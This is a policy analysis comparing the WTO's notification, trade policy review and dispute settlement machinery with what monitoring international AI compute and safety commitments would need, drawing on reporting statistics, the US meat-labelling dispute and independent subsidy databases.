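# The WTO's notification, review and dispute machinery as a model for monitoring international AI commitments

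## What the WTO asks of its members, and what an AI agreement would ask

Through the World Trade Organization (WTO), more than 160 governments make and monitor promises about trade, such as how high their tariffs may go, which subsidies they may pay, and how they treat foreign goods, services and patents. The WTO opened in 1995 and took over the rules of an older treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. Its members include the United States, China, the European Union and Russia, which compete with and often distrust one another. Some of these governments are also rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have drafted agreements that would limit the computing power a country may use to train an AI system. Other proposals would have governments make sure that developers test powerful systems before release. Any such agreement needs a way for each side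 to check whether the other is keeping its word. Could rival powers monitor promises about AI the way governments monitor promises about trade?

WTO members report their own trade measures to one another, a process the WTO calls notification. They also examine each member's policies as a whole at regular intervals, in a trade policy review. When one member thinks another has broken the rules, it can take the matter to a tribunal.

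### Notifications

A notification is a report that a member must file on its own measures, such as a subsidy, an import quota or a new standard for electrical goods. Other members can read it and ask questions about it in the committee that oversees the relevant agreement.

In the WTO's first two years a working group of members went through all the notification duties in the agreements on goods. It sorted them into three types, which the WTO's *Reports of the Subsidiary Bodies to the Council for Trade in Goods* (1996) set out:

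- One-time notifications describe the situation when the rules first take effect for a member. Members had 90 days, for example, to list any investment rules that conflicted with the new agreement on such measures.
- Periodic notifications fall due on a calendar, from twice a year to once every three years. A questionnaire on import licensing is due every 30 September.
- Ad hoc notifications follow an event. A government that plans a new food safety rule with a significant effect on trade has to tell the others about it.

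The group counted 175 obligations and procedures and classed 26 of them as periodic. Some have since changed. The count left out services and intellectual property, which have their own lists. A 2026 WTO training presentation lists, among the services duties, reporting every regulatory change that significantly affects trade.

Two features of the WTO's notification system matter for a comparison with AI. Under the *Decision on Notification Procedures*, which ministers agreed in 1994, reporting a measure leaves open whether it is legal, so a government can disclose a doubtful subsidy without conceding a case. The decision also created a central registry, which sends each member a yearly list of the regular reports it owes and reminds it of those it has missed. The decision sets no penalty for ignoring the reminder, and many members do not file everything they owe.

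If a member does not report a measure, another member can report it instead (a counter-notification). The WTO's staff, the Secretariat, do not audit the reports. The WTO presentation distinguishes between whether a member has filed a report, whether it filed on time, whether the report is complete and whether it is of good quality. According to the presentation, only other members can assess completeness and quality.

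### Trade policy reviews

Members notify the WTO of individual measures, while a trade policy review covers all of one member's trade policies. The other members read two reports, one by the government under review and one by the Secretariat, and then question that government's officials at a meeting. The largest traders are reviewed most often.

The WTO's review of members' trade policies has no legal force. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the review is meant to improve adherence to the rules through greater transparency, and it cannot be used to enforce specific obligations, to argue a legal dispute or to impose new commitments. Committee questioning is not binding either. Japan's trade ministry, METI, notes that committees impose no duty to correct a measure, so the governments concerned have to settle the matter themselves or go to dispute settlement.

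### One complaint, from consultations to retaliation

The third part of the machinery, dispute settlement, does produce binding rulings. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure, and a dispute over meat labels went through every stage. From 2009 the United States required shops to tell customers which country their beef and pork came from. Canada and Mexico, which sell live cattle and pigs to American buyers, complained that the rule discriminated against their animals.

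**Consultations.** The complaining government first asks for talks. The other side has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin talks. If 60 days pass from the request without a settlement, the complainant may ask for a panel. The talks are confidential and no third party judges them. *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* (Reich, 2017) estimates that about 20% of disputes end at this stage in an agreed solution. In the dispute over American country-of-origin labeling, Mexico requested consultations on 17 December 2008 (USTR, *Certain Country of Origin Labeling (COOL) Requirements (Mexico)*).

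All the members, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, set up a panel, normally of three people proposed by the Secretariat. If the two sides cannot agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. Panellists serve as individuals, take no instructions from governments, and do not come from the countries in dispute unless both sides consent. They hear the parties and any other member with a substantial interest, show the parties a draft, and then report whether the disputed measure breaks the rules. A complainant that proves a breach does not also have to prove damage, which is presumed unless the defendant shows otherwise.

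The panel is supposed to report within nine months at most. In the meat case it took two years, from 19 November 2009 to 18 November 2011, according to the WTO's official summary of the dispute, *US – COOL* (2021).

**Appeal.** Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven people, three of whom hear each case. They have 60 days to rule, or 90 at most. The United States appealed in March 2012, and that June the Appellate Body upheld the finding of discrimination. The cheapest way for an American slaughterhouse to comply with the labelling rule was to buy only American animals. The rule also made producers keep records far more detailed than the information shoppers received, so the judges did not accept that informing consumers justified the difference in treatment.

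A panel or appeal report binds nobody until the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Most WTO decisions need consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects, and under that rule a losing government could block a report. The body instead adopts a report unless there is a consensus against adopting it, a rule known as negative consensus. Since the winning government would have to join that consensus, adoption is close to automatic. The same rule applies to setting up panels and authorising retaliation.

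The rule does not apply to the appointment of Appellate Body judges, which a single objection can block. For that reason, the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. It was still working when members adopted the meat rulings on 23 July 2012.

**Compliance period.** The losing government must bring its measure into line with the rules. If it cannot do so at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time". The two sides can agree on the length. If they don't, an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as a guideline. Here the arbitrator allowed ten months, as Mondaq's *Canada's Retaliation Plan Against the USA's COOL Measures* reports. On the last day, 23 May 2013, the United States had a revised rule ready that required labels to show where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered.

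Canada and Mexico thought the new rule was no better than the old one. When the parties disagree about whether a change is enough, a compliance panel decides. It consists of the original three panelists if possible, and it has 90 days to rule. This case returned to the original panel on 25 September 2013. The panel ruled against the United States in October 2014, the United States appealed again, and the Appellate Body confirmed the result in May 2015.

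**Authorised retaliation.** If the loser keeps the illegal measure in place, the winner can negotiate for compensation, which is voluntary and usually means better trade terms on something else. If that fails, the winner can ask the members for permission to withdraw trade benefits from the loser, typically by raising tariffs on its exports. The amount withdrawn must be equivalent to the harm, and an arbitrator sets it if the loser objects. Canada and Mexico asked for about US$3 billion. On 7 December 2015 the arbitrators allowed roughly a third of that, US$781 million a year for Canada and US$228 million for Mexico.

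Eleven days later the US Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork. The Dispute Settlement Body still granted the authorisation on 21 December, but Canada and Mexico never used it. The Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* describes them as keeping it in reserve until the repeal had taken effect at the border.

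The system worked in that the losing government changed its law, but this took seven years. Few complaints go that far. By the end of 2019, members had filed 535 requests for consultations, which produced 205 panel reports, and only 14 disputes had reached arbitration over retaliation (Vidigal 2022, *Remedies and Compliance*).

A WTO ruling does not compensate the winner for past losses. International courts outside trade start from the principle, stated by the Permanent Court of International Justice in the 1920s, that a state that breaks its obligations should "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". A WTO panel can only recommend that the illegal measure end. Retaliation does not repair the earlier damage either, since it transfers no money to the injured industry and has to stop once the loser complies. The Canadian and Mexican ranchers who sold fewer animals between 2009 and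 2015 received no compensation from the United States. A government can therefore break a rule for years while it fights the case, and owe nothing for that period if it complies at the end.

Vidigal argues that this is less of a defect than it looks, because the aim is to stop trade quarrels from escalating through uncontrolled tit-for-tat. Members may not decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules and then punish it. They must go through the procedure, which limits how far they can retaliate. The argument is reasonable for tariffs, where the harm builds up slowly and ends when the tariff does. It would be weaker for a breach whose effects outlast the conduct.

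### Where the machinery came from

Governments built the three parts at different times and have since changed all of them. The GATT of 1947 already allowed its parties to investigate a complaint jointly and to authorise retaliation. In practice they preferred to issue a ruling, give the offender time to comply, and keep retaliation as a threat. By 1979 they had authorised retaliation in only one case, by the Netherlands against American restrictions on dairy imports.

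In 1979 the GATT's parties wrote down their customary practices in the *Understanding Regarding Notification, Consultation, Dispute Settlement and Surveillance*. They undertook to notify trade measures "to the maximum extent possible", preferably before the measures took effect, and to review developments in the trading system regularly. The 1994 decision that set up the WTO's registry repeats this soft wording and adds a list of measures to guide members on what to report.

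Governments then agreed on trade policy reviews in 1988, partway through the negotiations that would create the WTO, and began them provisionally in 1989, for goods only (Grammling 2009, *WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism*). Binding dispute rules followed with the WTO in 1995. Under the GATT, the parties had adopted panel reports by consensus, so the losing party could block a ruling against it. The WTO rules removed this veto through negative consensus, which requires a consensus to reject a report rather than to adopt it.

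Governments traded under common rules for more than thirty years before they spelled out a general duty to report, and for almost fifty before they gave up the power to block a ruling. By then they knew fairly well what the rules meant and the likely consequences of losing a case.

### What governments might promise about AI

An AI agreement would start without that history, and its content is still undecided. The proposals concern the computing power that goes into AI systems and the way developers handle the systems they build.

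Computing power, or compute, mostly means specialised chips in data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for monitoring and enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, five include reports on how owners use them, and two include caps on chip production. Many such schemes use a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The threshold can be the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one system, or a speed in operations per second. A government might declare its country's stock of chips, report each training run above the threshold, and accept a ceiling on either.

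Compute became a candidate for monitoring because it is physical and comes from few suppliers. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm easily and without leaving a trace abroad, but chips have to be made in factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. An inspector who could track these companies' output could in principle follow every new chip to its destination. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

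Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. The facilities it had identified held only 15% of the total, although it had looked only for large sites. Compute is also a stand-in for what governments worry about, the capabilities of AI systems. If developers learn to build a dangerous system with fewer chips, a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous systems each year, and inspectors have to find smaller sites.

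Safety commitments would deal with the AI systems themselves. A government could promise that developers in its territory will test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons, before releasing them. It could also promise to report serious incidents, such as an AI system breaking into computers it was not supposed to reach, and to require developers to publish the safety rules they follow. None of these commitments sets a quantity that can be counted, and two governments can both report that testing took place but mean very different things by it.

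The WTO's types of notification fit most of these promises well enough, but a rough comparison shows that checking whether the reports are true would be harder.

| Commitment | What a government would report | Nearest WTO type | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Number, type and location of chips | One-time, then periodic | Sales records, factory output, site visits |
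| Large training runs | Compute used, place and date | Ad hoc | Measurements inside the data centre, or a rerun of part of the work |
| Caps on compute or chip production | Totals for the year | Periodic | All of the above, plus a search for hidden sites |
| Testing before release | Tests and results | Ad hoc | Access to the model |
| Incident reports | What happened and what followed | Ad hoc | Victims, whistleblowers, system logs |
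| Published safety rules | The text and later changes | One-time, then ad hoc | Nothing to read the text; inside access to see whether staff follow it |

### Reporting, verification and adjudication

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement into three components: rules that define the parties' commitments, an institution that enforces the rules and resolves disputes, and technical means of checking compliance. The WTO has thousands of pages of rules and, at least until 2019, had one of the busiest international courts in the world, but it has very few technical means of checking compliance.

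The gap is easy to miss because people use "monitoring" for several different activities. Suppose a treaty caps each country at one million AI chips. A government that declares it has 900,000 is reporting. If inspectors from outside the government count the chips in its data centres and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records, that is verification. Suppose the inspectors then find another 200,000 chips that a company from that country rents in a third country. Deciding whether the treaty counts those towards the cap is adjudication. A court cannot make up for missing inspectors, because it would hear only about the 900,000 chips the government declared. If there were inspectors but no court, the two governments would be left arguing over the rented chips.

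WTO panels have some power to gather facts. They can consult experts and seek information from any person or body they think appropriate, but they must first inform the government on whose territory the source is. Under the WTO dispute rules, that government "should respond promptly and fully" to requests for information, but panels have no right to enter buildings or seize documents.

The WTO has mostly managed without a right of inspection because breaches of trade rules are usually visible. Customs officers can collect a tariff only if it appears in a published schedule. The American labelling rule was a public regulation, and the ranchers who lost sales because of it complained to their governments. Subsidies are the main exception, since a government can support a company quietly, through cheap loans or land, and foreign competitors may only be able to guess the amount. A secret training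 run would be more like a subsidy, but even harder to detect, because foreign companies would not necessarily lose sales while it was under way.

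## The official record: how many notifications members submit

The WTO Secretariat counts the notifications members owe and the ones they submit, and publishes lists of who has filed. These counts show how well governments report on themselves when not reporting has almost no consequences.

### The submission rate

The Secretariat sums up the record in a submission rate. The WTO training presentation gives the formula:

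Submission rate = (notifications submitted ÷ notifications expected) × 100

Suppose a member owes 20 one-time notifications, such as the text of its anti-dumping law, which governs extra duties on unfairly cheap imports. It also owes 10 periodic notifications, such as its yearly answers on import licensing. If it has filed 18 of the one-time notifications and 4 of the periodic ones, its overall submission rate is 73.3% (22 of 30), but its rate for periodic notifications is 40%.

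Most WTO notifications concern goods, for which the notification rate rose from 77.6% at the end of 2024 to 78.7% at the end of 2025, according to Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* (2026). The rate is much lower for least developed members, the poorest countries in the United Nations' classification. At the end of 2024 it was 53.2% overall, 60.2% for one-time notifications and 39.9% for periodic ones.

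The overall rate for these countries is closer to the one-time rate, which implies that one-time notifications make up about two-thirds of what the Secretariat expects from them. A government that submitted a law in 1996 still gets credit for it, so the overall rate can stay fairly high while little new information arrives. The periodic rate would matter much more under a treaty on AI chips, since a declaration of chip stocks from the year of signature would be nearly useless five years later.

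Ad hoc notifications are even harder to measure. Kwa and Lunenborg (2019) point out in *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO* that the Secretariat's yearly lists of who has filed omit them, although 106 of the 175 notification obligations that the WTO's working group counted in 1996 were ad hoc. The Secretariat would already have to know what a member's government had done to work out how many ad hoc notifications the member owed. An AI agreement would have the same gap, because nobody could calculate a submission rate for reports of large training runs or safety incidents without an independent count of the runs and incidents.

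Even working out how many periodic notifications to expect takes some judgement. Committees differ on whether to count the European Union as one member or its member states separately, and Britain's departure complicated the count. A country that leaves the least developed category may also have to report more often.

The submission rate does not measure the timeliness, quality or completeness of notifications. If one of the four periodic notifications in the example had arrived three years late, and another had listed only half of the government's subsidies, the rate would still be 73.3%.

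Timeliness is the easiest of these gaps to fill. The Secretariat has lacked filing dates in a form a database can handle, but in November 2026 members told it to produce a yearly report with timeliness indicators as well as submission rates. The report will cover 92 requirements across 18 WTO bodies, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). Other members will still have to judge whether notifications are complete and of good quality.

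Some defects are visible in the notifications themselves. Since 2012 members have had to list all their quantitative restrictions (bans, quotas and similar limits on imports or exports) every two years. By April 2017 only 32 members had submitted anything. Twenty of them gave incomplete tariff codes or none, and the codes are needed to tell exactly which goods a restriction covers. Thirteen members gave no legal justification for some of their restrictions, 85 in all. Kwa and Lunenborg, who take these figures from the Secretariat, also found gaps in a 2018 subsidy notification from the United States. The WTO's form calls for statistics that would let others assess a subsidy's effects on trade, but for its farm income and disaster programmes the United States replied that any such effects were "difficult to determine".

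### Subsidies

Members have agreed to file a full report on their subsidies every two years. The 2025 reports were due on 30 June that year, but 100 members had not filed them by 30 April 2026. Another 78 reports were missing from the 2023 round and 80 from the 2021 round, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

The committee met again on 30 October 2026. By then 73 members had filed their 2025 reports, only seven more than six months earlier despite reminders, and 93 had not. The WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026) puts the submission rate at 44% for the 2025 round, compared with 77% for the 1995 round.

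The comparison exaggerates the decline somewhat, because governments have had three decades to submit their 1995 reports and only sixteen months to submit those for 2025, and the WTO has admitted dozens of new members since 1995. But late filing does not seem to close much of the gap. In April 2026, the 2021 round was still missing slightly more reports than the 2023 round, even though governments had been given two more years to complete it.

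These rates include "nil" notifications, in which a government states that it has no subsidies to report. A nil notification takes little work, yet the United States complained in May 2026 that some members had failed to send them for decades. Other members can test a nil report and hold it against the government if it proves false, whereas a missing report may mean that there are no subsidies, that nobody has looked for them, or that the government prefers not to say.

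The count of missing reports also gives every member the same weight, whether it spends billions on its industries or almost nothing. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had all filed for 2025 by April 2026. The governments that had not filed probably pay a small part of the world's subsidies. Russia is a partial exception among the larger economies, as the committee was still discussing its 2019 report in October 2026. A government that has filed may still have left subsidies out, and for the largest economies this matters more than whether they file. Independent subsidy data and counter-notifications can provide some evidence of how complete their reports are.

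Subsidies are hard to report even for a willing government. Officials first have to decide what counts. The programme of a WTO workshop in November 2026 included an exercise on the three elements they must identify: a financial contribution by the government, a benefit to the recipient, and specificity, meaning that the support goes to particular firms or industries. Whether a cheap loan from a state bank meets the test depends on what a commercial bank would have charged. Officials then have to gather details of subsidy programmes from many ministries, and often from regional governments that have no dealings with the WTO.

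Governments also have a reason to hold back, because a detailed report makes it easier for other members to challenge a subsidy or put duties on the subsidised goods. Under the 1994 decision on notifications, a government does not concede any point of law by reporting, but its competitors still get the figures.

### Draft product and food safety rules

Members are much more willing to report planned product standards and food safety rules than subsidies. They submit several thousand notices about these standards and rules a year, many for routine changes such as a new limit on a pesticide residue or a new label for household appliances. A complete round of subsidy reports would be 166 documents every two years.

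Members notify draft product standards partly because it takes little work. The regulator already has the draft and only needs to attach it to a short form. The rule will become public anyway, so notifying it reveals no secrets. Other governments can also comment while the rule is still a draft. Exporters want to know about the change before their goods reach the border, and a government that gives no warning can expect complaints in the committee. The WTO tracks product-standard notices on an online platform, ePing, and members were discussing how to improve the tracking in late 2025, according to the WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025).

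The record in services suggests that ease alone does not explain the difference. The services regulations that members must report are just as public, yet 84 members had sent only 772 notices of them by the end of 2022, according to *WTO Reform* (Hoda, 2023). That is fewer than 30 a year for the whole organisation. Members can notify a services rule after it has taken effect, when it is too late to influence the text, and services firms have no shipment waiting at a port. Governments seem to report most when foreign businesses want the information and can still act on it.

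Nobody knows how many draft rules members should have notified, so the thousands of notices they have submitted do not establish a high submission rate. The notices do show that members can report often when reporting takes little effort and others read the notices closely. Reporting published safety rules for AI developers would be fairly similar to reporting a product standard. Reporting chip stocks and training runs would be more like reporting subsidies, since officials would have to gather the information from companies and a rival could use it.

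### Unable or unwilling?

Governments that fail to report may lack the staff, or they may want to hide something. Training and simpler forms would help an understaffed ministry but would do nothing about deliberate concealment.

Karlas and Parízek (2019), in *Supply of Policy Information in the World Trade Organization*, made the first systematic statistical study of how fully members meet their notification obligations. Using data on one-time and regular notifications from 1995 to 2014, they found that members' compliance rates ranged from below 20% to well above 80%. They tested five explanations for the differences, some concerning what governments want from trade policy and others concerning their institutions, and the data supported four. Administrative capacity and membership in international organisations stood out, and larger economies had much better records than smaller ones.

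These findings favour inability as the main explanation for the worst records, but they are correlations, and economic size could matter for several reasons. A large economy can afford a large trade ministry, has more at stake in the WTO, and has partners with more reason to notice a missing report. The study measures whether governments file, so it cannot detect a capable government that files on time but leaves out its most awkward programmes. It therefore helps explain why a small, poor country sends nothing, but is much less useful for judging how candid the large powers are.

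Related research on the regular reports found that a government's reporting record also depends on how much other governments report. If so, poor reporting by some governments may lead others to report less, so a new agreement should try to get its largest parties reporting early.

Hoda, a former deputy director-general of the WTO, judged the notification record of the 50 or so largest trading nations "reasonably satisfactory", with weak spots such as import licensing and quantitative restrictions. The record of the 35 least developed members was dismal. Twenty-nine of them had sent no list of quantitative restrictions in ten years, and 22 had sent no subsidy report in any of the four rounds due between 2015 and 2021. When the Secretariat asked delegations about the problem in the 1990s, one representative said his country had two officials in Geneva to cover every international organisation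 there, and two more in the capital.

Training does not solve this shortage, because it does not add officials to handle the work, and the WTO's 1996 handbook on notifications for goods runs to 821 pages. These countries may also have little reason to hire more officials. As Hoda notes, they trade so little that changes in their policies hardly affect anyone else, and they gain little from following other countries' policies. Low stakes may explain their missing notifications as much as inability does, and the gaps probably do little harm.

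Rich members have gaps in their records that inability cannot explain. According to Kwa and Lunenborg, by early 2018 the United States had sent two notices of new services rules since 1995, one in 2000 and one in 2010. Albania had sent 122, Switzerland 65 and China 58. The European Union sent none from 2000 to 2012. The United States, Japan and Canada had each failed to answer the import licensing questionnaire in several years, while the European Union had answered it every year. No member had met all its obligations.

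Neglect is a more likely cause of most of these gaps than secrecy, because import licensing rules and American services regulations are public. But governments with ample staff evidently choose which duties to take seriously, sometimes for political reasons. In 2017 four African cotton-producing countries proposed detailed reporting on farm subsidies that benefit cotton growers, targeting a class of subsidies that WTO rules allow without limit and on which members give little detail. The United States and other developed countries refused to take up the proposal.

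The second group of cases is the relevant one for an agreement between AI powers. The United States and China have enough officials to count data centres, so lack of capacity would be a poor excuse if either failed to report fully. The WTO's overall submission rate is almost useless for estimating how likely such a failure is.

### The attempt to penalise late reporters

In November 2018 the United States, the European Union, Japan, Argentina and Costa Rica proposed penalties for members that did not report. Australia and Taiwan soon joined them. The sponsors cited a "chronic low level of compliance". According to IISD's *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist* (2020), several members also complained that negotiating new limits on farm subsidies was pointless if nobody knew how large existing subsidies were.

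The idea came from the WTO's treatment of members that fall behind on their budget contributions. Under the draft, which Kwa and Lunenborg reprint in full, the penalties would have grown with the delay. A member more than a year late would have faced these measures:

- Its representatives could not chair WTO bodies.
- Other governments would not have to answer its questions in their trade policy reviews.
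- It would pay a supplement to the WTO budget, for which the draft suggested 5% of its normal contribution.
- The Secretariat would report on its record every year, and it would come up by name in the General Council, where all members meet.

Under the proposal, the WTO would have labelled a member an "Inactive Member" after two years of overdue notifications, and its representatives would have spoken after those of all other members. The sponsors proposed no change to the member's trade rights, so its exports would have kept the same access to foreign markets however long it failed to notify.

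Under the draft, a developing country could also ask the Secretariat for help, and a member that had explained what assistance it needed would have been exempt from the penalties. On paper, the penalties would have applied to governments that neither reported nor asked for help.

Developing countries strongly opposed the draft. They mainly argued that most of the failures came from a lack of staff and money, which penalties would not fix. They also objected to its encouragement of counter-notifications under every goods agreement, including those that make no provision for them. They called the draft lopsided because it covered goods but left out services and intellectual property, where rich countries had gaps of their own.

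Kwa and Lunenborg, writing for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, went through the text clause by clause. Some of their criticisms are hard to answer. The draft would penalize a member that failed to provide a "complete" notification and withdraw the exemption from one that had not "cooperated" with the Secretariat, but it did not say who would decide either question. Secretariat staff would have to judge governments, which could make them look partisan and might require access to confidential information. Members more than three years behind on their dues already lose most technical assistance, so they could not have used the exemption properly. Kwa and Lunenborg also noted that the draft gave governments two years to file farm reports, and the United States was usually about two years behind with its own.

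The exemption weakens their broader claim that the plan took no account of capacity, since a ministry with two officials could at least have written to explain that it was short of staff. The underlying dispute was over who would judge that explanation.

Adopting the draft required consensus, so the governments most likely to face penalties could block it. An earlier American version had failed at the ministerial conference of December 2017, and the goods council reached no agreement in November 2018 either. By April 2019 Canada and New Zealand had joined, bringing the number of sponsors to nine (Agence Europe, 2019). The sponsors softened the text with each revision. They dropped the financial penalty early, and by the twelfth revision they had withdrawn all the other penalties and the encouragement of counter-notifications. They also added a promise to look at simpler forms.

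When Hoda described the draft in November 2023, all that remained was a plan to revive the working group on notifications and to examine each member's reporting record in its trade policy review. Members still disagreed about that examination and about whether to include services and intellectual property. Hoda thought the threat of punishment had been a "false step" that might have delayed an agreement by a few years. He would let the smallest countries report once every five years, or only in the year of their trade policy review. He would also shorten the forms. The import licensing questionnaire dates from 1971 and still includes questions about textile quotas that no longer exist.

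The subsidies committee still depends on persuasion. In October 2026 its chair promised to contact late governments, ask why they were late, and offer help. The Secretariat had invited 33 members to its next round of training on subsidy reports, and nine had accepted. The low number suggests that training alone would not get governments to report, though a ministry with very few staff may be unable to spare one for a trip to Geneva. The chair also announced a webinar for early 2027 on using AI tools to prepare notifications. The tools might cut drafting time, but someone would still have to get the figures from the ministries that hold them.

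The episode suggests that penalties for failing to notify are easier to write into a treaty at the start than to add later, when governments that are behind on their notifications can vote against them. The problem would be worse in a two-party agreement on AI, because each side could veto any new penalty aimed at itself.

### First reports under the fisheries agreement

The WTO's newest agreement, the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, entered into force on 15 September 2025. It bans support for illegal fishing and for fishing certain depleted stocks. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Fisheries Subsidy Panel Holds First Meet* reports that 119 members had accepted it by May 2026. The WTO's *Members adopt rules of procedure at first Fisheries Subsidies Committee meeting* notes that 12 members had by then filed their first notifications on the regional fisheries organisations they belong to.

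By the end of October 2026, 28 members had sent in 78 notifications, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). Those 28 are less than a quarter of the members that had accepted the agreement by May. The committee reviewed 34 of the notifications, from 20 members. Most governments started with the simplest lists. Seventeen members had listed the regional fisheries organisations to which they belong, and eleven had listed vessels and operators that they had found to be fishing illegally. Only Albania, Costa Rica and Switzerland had described their fisheries regimes and the measures they had taken to carry out the agreement.

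The low count after thirteen months is unsurprising, because governments had been reporting without an agreed form. The committee was still considering draft templates in October. The fisheries agreement also provides funding, which the penalty proposal did not. A fund that helps poorer members carry out the agreement had approved 43 grants worth about US$5.1 million and was supporting 41 developing and least developed members.

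## Outside data: what members leave out of their reports

To find subsidies missing from a government's report, other WTO members have to compare it with documents not written for the WTO, such as a published budget or a company's accounts. Wolfe notes in *Is World Trade Organization Information Good Enough?* that a government knows more about its own policies than its trading partners do, and that in 2017 a group of 47 members complained that the information they received was often late, incomplete or of low quality.

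The WTO's own staff, the people who run an independent database, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and rival governments have all tried to fill the gaps in members' reports.

### The Secretariat's monitoring reports

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, leaders of the G20 group of large economies promised not to raise new trade barriers. The following April they asked the WTO to report publicly on whether they were keeping the promise. The Secretariat has monitored trade measures ever since, and its reports now cover all WTO members.

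According to a WTO note on its method, the Director-General writes to every member in March and September to ask what trade measures it has taken. Secretariat staff also search notifications, government websites and outside databases. They send everything they find to the government concerned, which can confirm or correct it. If the government does not confirm a measure but the source is reliable, the staff still count it and mark it "not confirmed" in a public database.

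A government that ignores a notification duty leaves a gap in the record, but it cannot keep a measure out of the Secretariat's monitoring report by staying silent. In 2025, only 71 members, accounting for about three-quarters of world imports, replied to the Secretariat's requests, according to the WTO's *Overview of Developments in the International Trading Environment* (2025). The United States and India were not among them. The United States was raising tariffs on much of the world at the time, but the staff could still record the increases from public sources. The Secretariat estimated that import measures linked to developments since early 2025, including the American tariffs, applied to US$2.35 trillion of goods, or 9.9% of world imports.

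The latest report, which the WTO (2026) summarised on 17 November, counts 1,229 new measures in 2025 and 1,048 in the first half of 2026. Of the 2026 measures, 466 made trade easier and 333 restricted it or otherwise did not make it easier. The rest were presumably trade remedies, such as anti-dumping duties, which the Secretariat counts separately. Import restrictions and similar measures introduced since 2009 and still in force covered 21.3% of world imports by the end of June 2026, the highest share on record.

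Trade is "covered" if a measure applies to the goods, whether or not trade in them has fallen, so a 2% tariff covers as much trade as a 50% tariff on the same goods. The reports also take no position on whether a measure is legal or justified.

The method works well for tariffs, which are hard to hide in any case, but poorly for subsidies, the measures governments most often fail to notify. The Secretariat also asks members about their economic support measures, and in 2025, 35 members volunteered 1,013. The European Union and its 27 member states made up 28 of the 35. The United States, China, Japan and India sent nothing. The Secretariat stopped publishing lists of these measures in 2017 because so few members took part that the result would have been "unbalanced and non-credible reporting". A published list would have made the governments that answered look like the world's main subsidisers.

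### Global Trade Alert

Global Trade Alert is an independent database of trade and industrial policies, led by the economist Simon Evenett. Its staff do not ask governments to confirm what they find. According to Evenett (2021), staff look for policy changes, record the details, and check each change against seven tests. A second reviewer checks the entry before publication, and staff update it afterwards. Two of the tests, "credible action" and "meaningful change", are meant to keep out vague promises and trivial adjustments.

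Most of the evidence comes from governments. *Corporate Subsidies & Global Trade Rules* (Evenett, 2025) reports that 99% of its subsidy records come from either an official source or a declaration the company was legally required to make. Each record links to its source, so anyone can check it.

The database contains far more measures than the WTO's lists. *GTA Monthly Roundup* (Angeles and Sancho, 2026) recorded 732 developments for February 2026, and the project's later roundups recorded 805 for March, 777 for April and 823 for June. These four months total 3,137, about three times what the WTO recorded for the whole half-year.

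Subsidies explain much of the difference, since the WTO leaves them out of its count. By December 2025, Global Trade Alert's *Activity Tracker* listed 12,835 financial grants and 12,178 state loans, against 9,990 import tariffs. Global Trade Alert also covers foreign investment, public procurement and sanctions, which mostly fall outside the WTO's count of measures on goods. Its monthly totals include proposals, whereas the WTO counts measures that governments have introduced. The June figure, for example, included a European plan for a new semiconductor law and American tariffs that were still under discussion. Neither source includes product standards or food safety rules in its totals.

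The gap is wider when the comparison is limited to industrial support, although the definitions still differ. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), working with Global Trade Alert, counted 3,820 industrial policy measures across 75 countries in 2024. WTO members voluntarily reported 328 support measures in the monitoring year ending in October 2024.

The larger count does not measure how much governments spend. The entries added to the database in June 2026 include both an American commitment to lend US$17.5 billion for nuclear reactors and a Beijing district's offer of up to US$690,000 to financial firms that upgrade their branches. Evenett acknowledges that the benefits companies receive are hard to compare across types of subsidy.

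The counts also don't reliably rank countries. The roundup for June 2026 lists 163 new measures by the United States, 100 by the European Union and its members, and 47 by China. China may have done less that month, or its government may have published less, and the database doesn't show which. Evenett says local governments, development banks and other state investment funds often fail to publish complete and timely information. Staff also discover some measures late, so the most recent totals are always too low.

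In *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, IMF economists Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026) estimated subsidy rates from the number of subsidies in each country between 2015 and 2023, then used these rates in a model of world trade. They found that subsidies raised net exports in strategic sectors, especially for China, with smaller effects for the European Union and the United States. The estimates help judge the likely scale of the problem, but they depend on assumptions linking the number of subsidies to the amount of money, and they could not prove that a particular government had left a particular subsidy out of its report.

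### Company accounts

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, studies subsidies by starting with the companies that receive them. *Government subsidies in manufacturing sectors*, by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, says this is necessary because there is little reliable, internationally comparable information on what each government spends on manufacturing. But large companies with outside investors have to publish their accounts, which often show the grants and tax breaks they received, what they owe and the interest they paid.

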